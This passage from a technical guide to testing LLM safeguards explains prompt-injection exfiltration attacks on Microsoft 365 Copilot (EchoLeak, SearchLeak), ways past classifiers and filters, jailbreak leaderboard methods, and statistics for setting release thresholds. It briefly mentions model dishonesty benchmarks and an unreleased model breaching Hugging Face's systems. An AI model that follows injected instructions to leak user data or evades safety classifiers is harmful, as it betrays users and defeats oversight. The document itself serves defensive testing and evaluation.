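*Trust No AI* (2024) describes this kind of leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In a flaw from February 2024, a malicious email made Copilot create a link with data from the user's inbox hidden in it, though the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon solved a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links, which is effective but also removes useful ones.

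In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack on Copilot that needed no click. They named it EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources but does not reproduce it. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step added the email to the model's input along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically.

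The attack got past several controls. An injection classifier missed the email because the email read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed web links from Copilot's answers, but only those in the most common link format of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed links in another valid format, which gives the address separately from the link text. The last control was a content security policy, a list of domains from which the page could load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the attacker could use it as a relay.

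Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Tests of the output controls would have had a much better chance of catching EchoLeak than more injection tests. Markdown has only a few ways to write a link or an image, so a tester can try them all on the filter without using a model. The list of permitted domains is also finite, so a tester can check whether the services on it will fetch an address on a test server. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy to block a relay like the one in EchoLeak, based on reasoning rather than experiments. Such a policy protects users only if no service on the list will forward a request.

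### Streamed text

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another route through Copilot, which they described in *SearchLeak* (2026). The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's website that contained a search query, and Copilot treated the query as an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The permitted relay this time was Bing, which fetches an image when someone asks it to search for similar ones. Microsoft's official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the flaw as command injection. Microsoft has since fixed it.

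Copilot had a sanitiser that would have made the image harmless by turning it into plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the sanitiser changed it, as in the bank example. Varonis recommends sanitising text as it is displayed, and checking whether any permitted domain hosts a service that fetches addresses supplied by users.

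Some treatments are easy to apply to streamed text. A program can encode each `<` as it arrives, without waiting for the text that follows. Links and card numbers are harder because they may be split between two pieces, neither of which looks suspicious. The system has to hold back the end of the text until it can identify it, which delays the answer slightly. A stub can test this by sending the same answer many times, split at a different place each time. A 500-character answer can be split in two at 499 places, and the sanitised result should be the same for all of them.

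### Output classifiers

Encoding can't stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because the danger is in the information itself. To catch such answers, developers use output classifiers, which are guardrails that judge an answer's meaning. They are a form of content moderation, but they check the same text as the sanitiser and have the same difficulty with streaming.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the best-documented examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes training them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the prompt. After every token of the answer, another estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and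 stops it if the estimate is too high.

The prototype resisted attack but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

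To see how much each defence contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts people had used to attack the prototype. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well.

People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred English words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Testers can check for this error by using a stub that returns an answer the classifier is sure to flag, then counting the tokens that reach the user after the flag. Even without such an error, a classifier can't take back text the user has already received. Anthropic's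 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the current Claude Fable models sometimes block an answer partway through.

Attackers later got past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which seemed harmless without the prompt, and the classifier read only the answer. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The safeguards then needed 50% more compute, so the researchers also developed versions that use less.

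In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost of safeguards | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
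| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage system, a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which costs about three times as much. Compared with running the larger classifier on everything, the average cost is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model computes anyway while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

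The reduction in compute is clearer than the gain in security. The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt, but that rate was based on a single discovery. A second would have doubled it and put it above the exchange classifier's. The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop from that baseline is about a third.

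Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. But by May 2026, an automated attack could get past the classifiers on three Claude models in at least 92% of test cases, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026).

Average refusal rates can hide a large effect on particular users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other harmless questions. The effect was much stronger with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with safeguards that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

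In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses. This cut the number of biology requests sent to the other model by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model still couldn't help with much professional work in virology, toxicology or drug development. Testers therefore need harmless questions from each field where a classifier is likely to trigger, because a sample of all traffic may contain very few from biologists.

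## Setting pass/fail thresholds in advance

Whether an attack success rate of 2% is a pass or a failure depends on the threshold, a limit the team sets before running the test. A number alone isn't enough, because 2% could describe a strong system attacked by experts or a weak one tested with prompts copied from the internet.

### The parts of a threshold

Consider an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and can update their bank details in a company's payment system. The threat is an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's. A complete threshold for this threat has six parts:

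| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of attacks that leave the attacker's account number in the payment system |
| Attack set | The 500 invoice injections in version 3 of the test suite |
| Attacker effort | Ten attempts to revise each attack, seeing only whether the last one worked |
| Limit | At most 1% |
| Confidence | The team must be 95% sure that the true rate is within the limit |
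| Consequence of failing | No release until the team has repaired the system and repeated the test |

A team that leaves one of these parts unspecified can later turn a failure into a pass without changing the limit, for example by allowing the attacker one attempt instead of ten.

xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published one of the few numerical limits from a major developer. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. The rule specifies the metric, the questions, the limit and the consequence, but not the confidence required or the attacker's effort. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post about an earlier version with the same limit, points out that xAI didn't say whether the questions came with jailbreaks. If they didn't, a model could meet the limit even if a well-known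 jailbreak got it to answer every question.

Repeated attempts matter too. A model that answers each restricted question 4% of the time meets the limit, but an attacker who asks the same question 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Kinds of threshold

A zero-tolerance threshold is appropriate for irreversible harms. IMDA's starter kit calls such thresholds "hard gates" and recommends them for illegal content, such as terrorist material, and for high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. IMDA accepts that an application with a perfect score may still produce such content in rare cases, because the score reflects only the known cases in the test.

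If the limit is zero successful attacks, a judge with a false-positive rate of 3% will fail a perfect system, so a person has to check each success the judge reports. Each attack that testers add also makes the limit harder to meet, which rewards a team for keeping its suite small. The threshold should therefore state the minimum number and variety of attacks.

A maximum failure rate lets a model pass with some unsafe answers. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of answers to be safe, so a chatbot can pass with 80 unsafe ones. According to IMDA, the default allows for failures because most users are harmless and no application can resist every creative attack. This allowance is reasonable for embarrassing answers, but a determined attacker needs only one of the 80. Litmus therefore adds hard gates, which require an investigation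 if even one answer gives harmful specialist advice or could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

Where no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests requiring an application to be at least as safe as a reference point, such as its previous version, its underlying model, similar products, or a person doing the same job. Like the relative thresholds that Breck and colleagues described, a comparison with the previous version catches sudden declines. It can miss slow ones, because a system that loses one percentage point in each of ten releases ends up ten points worse without ever failing a one-point limit. Also comparing each release with a fixed reference version would catch the gradual decline.

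IMDA also allows teams to base a limit on a quick test of a small sample when they have nothing else to compare with. This is the weakest option, because a team that has seen how its system performs can choose a limit the system will meet.

Another kind of limit is a minimum amount of money or time, or a minimum number of attempts, that an attack must take to succeed. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described below, measures security this way.

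Capability thresholds serve a different purpose from pass/fail thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they identify capabilities that may pose unacceptable risks to society without effective safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

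A capability threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether those safeguards work. A model below the threshold can also be insecure. For example, a model that knows nothing about pathogens can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice.

Some tools turn scores into grades. Project Moonshot, the Singaporean toolkit, rates applications from A to E. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* says the grades are useful for comparisons but that users should judge for themselves what is acceptable. An A for resisting simple attacks may be enough for a library's chatbot but far too little for the invoice assistant.

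### Deriving a limit from tolerable harm

A team can derive a limit by starting with the harm it can tolerate and working backwards. Suppose the company with the invoice assistant expects 50,000 hostile documents a year and can tolerate at most five successful attacks:

limit = 5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.01%

Testing such a low limit takes tens of thousands of trials. A second control after the assistant can make the limit more practical. Suppose another program checks every change of bank details and stops 99% of the fraudulent ones. Only 1% of the attacks that get past the assistant then succeed:

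limit for the assistant = 5 ÷ (50,000 × 1%) = 1%

At this limit, 500 attacks a year get past the assistant. The second control stops 495 of them and the other five succeed.

This calculation assumes that the two controls fail independently, so an attack that gets past the assistant is no more likely than any other to get past the second control. Suppose the team found the 99% figure by testing the second control on every kind of attack. It would miss 500 of the 50,000. If those were the same 500 that get past the assistant, all of them would succeed, which is 100 times the tolerable number. If the two groups only partly overlapped, the second control might stop 90% of the attacks that get past the assistant, and 50 would succeed.

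Overlap is likely if both controls are language models reading the same invoice, because wording that misleads one may mislead the other. It is much less likely if an employee confirms each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. Testers can measure the overlap by collecting the attacks that beat the assistant and running only those against the second control. If few attacks beat the assistant, testers will need stronger ones to get a useful sample.

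The estimate of 50,000 attacks is also uncertain. Attackers don't choose their documents at random, either. Someone who finds an invoice that works will send it again, and if it gets past both controls every time, the sixth use will exceed the year's limit. The company therefore also needs a limit on how long a working attack can go unnoticed.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard

For some harms, nobody can predict how many attacks will occur, and even one success may be intolerable. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that meets its 75% cutoff.

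Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as embedding it in a fictional document. The others are 21 additions (such as giving the model a persona), 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and six follow-up messages. From the more than 100 million possible combinations, the researchers chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

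The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half were simpler requests with obvious harmful intent.

Trying every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 attacks per model, so the researchers narrowed them down for each model and field:

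1. They tried each combination on eight goals and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new goals and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 goals and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54.

The table gives the number of combinations that were universal in at least one field for the four main models, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

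| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Success rates by model and field followed almost the same pattern in the expert's set as in the random search's, so the expert mainly exploited the same weaknesses.

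The results also illustrate the problem with judging a model only against its predecessor. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A rule that a model must not be worse than its predecessor would have passed Grok 4.5 in biology but might have failed it in other fields. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that comparing versions shows whether a model has improved but not whether it is secure.

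Cost is an appealing measure because it includes the attacker's effort, which a success rate leaves out. But the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Timm and colleagues' headline costs are the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They also estimated the cost to an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first that works. This second estimate also adjusts for near-duplicates.

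The announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24 in cyber, its weakest field. The second estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four fields in which random search found a universal jailbreak. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the leaderboard is better evidence of which models are weaker than of what an attack would cost.

The estimated cost of an attack also depends on what developers charge for using their models, so a developer that halved its price would halve the estimate with no change in security. A cost threshold should therefore also state a minimum number of attempts. It should take account of who the attacker is, too, because a fraudster may give up when an attack costs more than it earns, but $14,000 is unlikely to stop a well-funded group that wants a chemical weapon.

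The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for cases where random search found nothing. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and even Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mainly reflects how much the researchers searched. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, but the judge often missed successes in that field, so some jailbreaks may have gone undetected.

The most important limitation is that all the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many goals would cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. So the leaderboard can separate weak safeguards from stronger ones, but it can't measure how strong the best ones are. The tests also used only chat, so they don't cover agents.

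FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack from the tested set can reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. This requirement is based on defences that several developers already use, rather than on a level of tolerable harm, which makes it hard for a company to claim that meeting it is impossible.

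FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the Standard when buying AI systems. It calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which also describes the Standard well. Publicly described defences would have made a failing model safer, but a pass is little evidence that a model resists other attacks. Under the leaderboard's definition, a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests in every field wouldn't count as universal, even though it would be very useful to an attacker.

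### What frontier developers publish

Most leading developers describe their requirements for safeguards in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds. The table summarises what five required of their safeguards against misuse once a model had dangerous capabilities, although xAI's limit applied to deployment in general.

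| Developer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red-teaming shows that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently |
| OpenAI | Each safeguard has a measure of its efficacy and an "efficacy threshold" |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body finds the safety case adequate |
| Microsoft | The model's risk level is "medium" once safeguards are in place |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

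Anthropic's wording covers the attacker's access and resources, unlike xAI's number. But "highly unlikely" and "consistently" are very open to interpretation. FAR.AI's cutoff of 75% is one possible definition of "consistently", and a stricter tester could reasonably choose 20%.

OpenAI's approach allows for a numerical threshold, but its framework doesn't give one for each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says the general direction of the framework's misuse safeguards is fine but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

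xAI has since dropped the only numerical limit in the table. The framework it adopted on 30 June (xAI, 2026) requires risks to be acceptable, with a margin of security, and says that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI can now consider evidence that the old limit left out, such as expert red-teaming and the reliability of the tests. But when Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5 two weeks later, outsiders had no published figure to compare the results with.

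In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which proposes ways to make safeguards comparable. According to the paper, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, the share of harmless prompts their safeguards block, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.

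Under the other recommendations, developers would report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. Requirements would become stricter as a model became more helpful for biological misuse, even within the same capability tier. Developers would also explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers could get access with fewer restrictions but more oversight.

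These proposals would make thresholds easier to compare, but someone would still have to choose the limits. GovAI's report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence to judge whether a product is secure enough against a particular type of attacker. Specifying the type of attacker is a clear improvement on using a single refusal rate. But averaging the evidence could let good monitoring hide weak access controls. Google's ML Test Score avoided a similar problem by using the lowest score from any area as the overall score.

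### Should the limit come before the result?

IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, so that they think about which risks are acceptable and can't change them to suit the results. By the time results arrive, a team may have announced a release date and spent months on the product. It also knows which threshold would let the product pass, and it can usually find a plausible reason to choose that one. Passing a threshold chosen this way provides almost no evidence that the product is secure.

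Even honest teams can mislead themselves if they choose the metric afterwards. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score a test, and a vulnerable system has a 20% chance of passing each. If the team chooses one in advance, the system has a 20% chance of passing. If the team can choose after seeing all five results, the chance is much higher, assuming that the results are independent:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

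In practice the results would be related, so the increase would be smaller.

xAI provides an example from a test of honesty rather than security. Its framework set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. To be deployed, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time. But in releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, xAI wrote that the MASK results didn't pose serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes, the published limit had no exception for particular uses. An exception for coding models might have been sensible, but it would have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the framework beforehand.

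One good objection to fixed limits is that they become outdated. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had determined that its upcoming model Astra may have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second version of the framework had said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but one model might already have reached that level when OpenAI announced the rewrite.

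Fixed thresholds also encourage developers to game the test. A developer that knows the attacks in a test can train its filters to recognise them, or keep making small changes until the system barely passes. Keeping some attacks secret helps, as does replacing them regularly. Keeping the threshold itself secret would be worse than publishing it, because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed.

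The last objection is that a number can hide the judgement behind it. The invoice assistant's limit of 0.01% depends on a guess about next year's attacks and a decision that five thefts are tolerable, so it is less precise than it looks. A pass can also hide serious failures. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may meet its threshold even if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous, and recommends examining the failures before accepting a pass.

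These objections support revising thresholds, but not changing them to suit a result. IMDA allows organisations to adjust thresholds after testing if they document the evidence. A team may tighten a threshold if the failures are worse than it expected, or relax it if another control reduces the harm. Relaxing a threshold is risky because a team with a failed result has a strong incentive to overestimate its other controls.

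A stricter rule is to record each change as a dated amendment, with the old limit, the new limit and the reason, and to apply the new limit only to the next run. The original result still counts as a failure. Teams can then update limits as new attacks appear, but a team could also relax the limit and run the same test again the next day. Each amendment should therefore have a reason other than the failed result, such as a new control that the team has tested separately, and someone outside the release team should approve the amendment.

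### The case for expert judgement

Some developers prefer to rely on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence includes test results, but also the threat model, the monitoring after release, and how quickly the developer can block a new attack.

Safety cases have an important advantage over fixed thresholds because experts can respond to what they learn during testing. A threshold can only cover threats that somebody anticipated, and attackers look for others. Experts may find that an agent resisted attacks only because it kept asking for more details, that the judge missed successful attacks, or that two controls have the same weakness. A team that follows only its threshold would release the system in all three cases.

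Experts can also weigh evidence that has no common unit. A developer may have to weigh a slightly higher attack success rate against much faster attack detection, and a formula written a year earlier is unlikely to get that right. Microsoft gives a similar reason for its qualitative capability thresholds, which it says offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. METR also quotes Google DeepMind's plan to update its safety cases after release if monitoring shows that the risk has changed.

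This approach is weak because the people judging the case often work for the company that wants to release the product. A standard such as "acceptable risk" is flexible enough to justify almost any decision, and outsiders can't check an argument they haven't seen. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed what four developers had disclosed about their safeguards against biological misuse. It found decent evidence of robustness from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were.

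Fixed limits can be combined with expert judgement. Experts should be able to reject a system that meets every limit, because they may have found a threat that the test missed, but they shouldn't be able to turn a failure into a pass. If the company still wants to release a system that failed, a named person can sign a waiver and take responsibility for the decision.

A safety case can also include its own pass/fail thresholds. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, required the company to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. For the invoice assistant, the safety case might rest on the claim that the second control stops at least 99% of the attacks that beat the assistant. If the control stopped only 90% in testing, the argument would fail, however persuasive the rest of it was.

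## How many trials a pass requires

The invoice assistant's threshold included a confidence level because a test only samples a system's behaviour. Running the same suite twice will usually give slightly different results, and the suite contains only some of the attacks the team could have written. The measured attack success rate is therefore an estimate of the true rate, which nobody can observe directly.

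### Confidence bounds

The usual way to describe the uncertainty is the binomial model. If each of n attacks has probability p of succeeding, the chance of exactly k successes is:

P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The statistical model assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one population of attacks, so that the result of one case gives no information about the next.

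Suppose a chatbot must answer at least 95% of attack prompts safely, and it answers 97 out of 100 safely. Its score is above the limit, but a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 95% would score 97 or better about 26% of the time. Testers find the one-sided 95% lower bound by reducing the assumed true rate until a score of 97 or better would occur only 5% of the time, which happens at about 92.4%. The chatbot would have to answer at least 99 of the 100 prompts safely for testers to be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

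This method is called Clopper-Pearson. A common shortcut, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, fails when successes are rare. If no attack succeeds, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the true success rate were known to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, the shortcut's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious.

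That is good advice for estimating a rate, but caution is useful in a release gate. After 300 trials without a successful attack, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%. A system with that true rate would have a 6.8% chance of a clean run, which is more than the 5% the team meant to allow. The Clopper-Pearson bound keeps this chance at or below 5% as long as the binomial model holds.

### Runs with no successful attacks

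The bound is easy to derive when every attack fails. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A 1% limit needs 299 clean trials, a 0.1% limit needs 2,995, and a 0.01% limit needs 29,956.

If some attacks succeed, the team needs more trials. For a 1% limit, one success raises the minimum from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. The invoice assistant's suite has 500 injections, so at most one may succeed, even though five successes would be a rate of exactly 1%.

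In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support a 1% limit. But a model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 59.4% chance of a perfect score on it. The largest suite had 2,100 prompts, far too few for a 0.01% limit. Kaur recommends publishing the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers, which for a perfect score on AdvBench is 0.57%, instead of only saying that no harmful output occurred.

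Running 30,000 trials need not be expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, puts the cost of a trial at $0.01 to $1, so 30,000 trials would cost $300 to $30,000. Writing 30,000 attacks that differ enough to count as independent is much harder.

A zero also means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audited developers' published results, points out that a reported 0% may not be an exact zero. Four successes in 1,000 trials, for example, round to 0% when results are given in whole numbers.

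The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. By the rule above, 6,000 failed attempts would support a bound of 0.05%. But Willison (2026), writing about 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection, noted that a more sophisticated attack might still get through.

### The two errors of a release gate

Requiring 95% confidence limits the chance of passing a bad version to 5%, but the chance of blocking a good one depends on how many trials the team runs. The table shows the chance of passing a gate with a 1% limit.

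| Trials | Successful attacks allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | 99.6% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

With 300 trials, the gate blocks a quarter of versions whose true rate is a tenth of the limit. Running more trials reduces these false blocks without passing more versions that exceed the limit. Comparing the measured rate directly with the limit, which allows three successes in 300, also reduces them, but the gate would then pass a version with a true rate of 1.5% about a third of the time.

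The confidence required depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator initially thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, it needs 915 clean trials before release is the better choice. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

Comparing two versions takes more trials than checking one against a limit. According to Kaur, testers need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

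*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system for deciding whether to release applications that answer from retrieved documents. In its simulations with different numbers of test questions, the stricter of two settings blocked or sent to review between 23.8% and 48.6% of unchanged versions. The looser setting held back fewer, but promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of versions that had become worse.

Running the same attacks on both versions makes a comparison more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between attacks cancel out. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the attacks whose results differ between versions. Suppose nine attacks succeed only against the new version and two only against the old one. If the versions were equally secure, each of these 11 attacks would be equally likely to have succeeded against either version. The chance of nine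 or more succeeding only against the new version would then be 3.3%, so the team has good reason to investigate.

Other differences are noise. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Claude Fable 5, with 200 injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. At least one attempt succeeded in eight scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 with them. The increase came from scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and chance could easily explain it (p ≈ 0.45).

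### Stopping early

A team can save trials by stopping once the answer is clear. But if it calculates an ordinary 95% bound after every batch and stops at the first favourable one, each check gives a bad version another chance to pass. AgentAssay instead adapts a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed.

Suppose a team considers a model version good if 0.1% of attacks succeed and bad if 1% do. After each trial, the team divides the probability of all the results so far if the version is good by their probability if it is bad. This ratio starts at 1. A failed attack multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and a successful attack multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1. The version passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 1/20.

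If every attack fails, the version passes after 332 trials. If one attack succeeds before then, the version needs 586 failed attacks to pass. Two successes block it if they come before 178 attacks have failed. A test with a fixed number of trials would need 628 to keep both error rates below 5%. With the sequential test, a version with a true attack success rate of 0.1% passes after 332 trials 72% of the time.

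The cutoff of 20 works because, for a bad version, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the team checks it after every trial. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labels, relies on the same principle. A version with a true rate between 0.1% and 1% can keep the test running for a long time, so the team should set a maximum number of trials and fail any version that reaches it.

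Some sequential methods suit rare events much better than others. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that passes a system when the upper bound on its error rate falls below the limit and fails it when the lower bound rises above the limit. The bounds remain valid whenever testing stops, but by the paper's formula, passing a system at a 1% limit would take about 32,000 trials without an error. The test is more practical for limits of 10% or 20%.

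Stopping early also requires running the attacks in random order. If a suite begins with its oldest and weakest attacks, a model could pass before facing a strong one. The assumptions of the Bayesian stopping method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) include a random order and a model that doesn't change during the test.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

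1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failure rates which looked close to zero after a few samples increased with more repetitions, then levelled off. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore runs each safety case three to five times and requires the system to pass every time. This is stricter than a single trial, but a system that fails 10% of the time against an attack still has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row.

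The formula works for one prompt, but not for an average over prompts of different difficulty. Suppose one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100, because more attempts don't help the prompts that never work. Real systems fall between this case and one where all prompts are equally difficult. The table compares the formula with two sets of results, one from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one from Anthropic's coding test without extra safeguards.

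| Model | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
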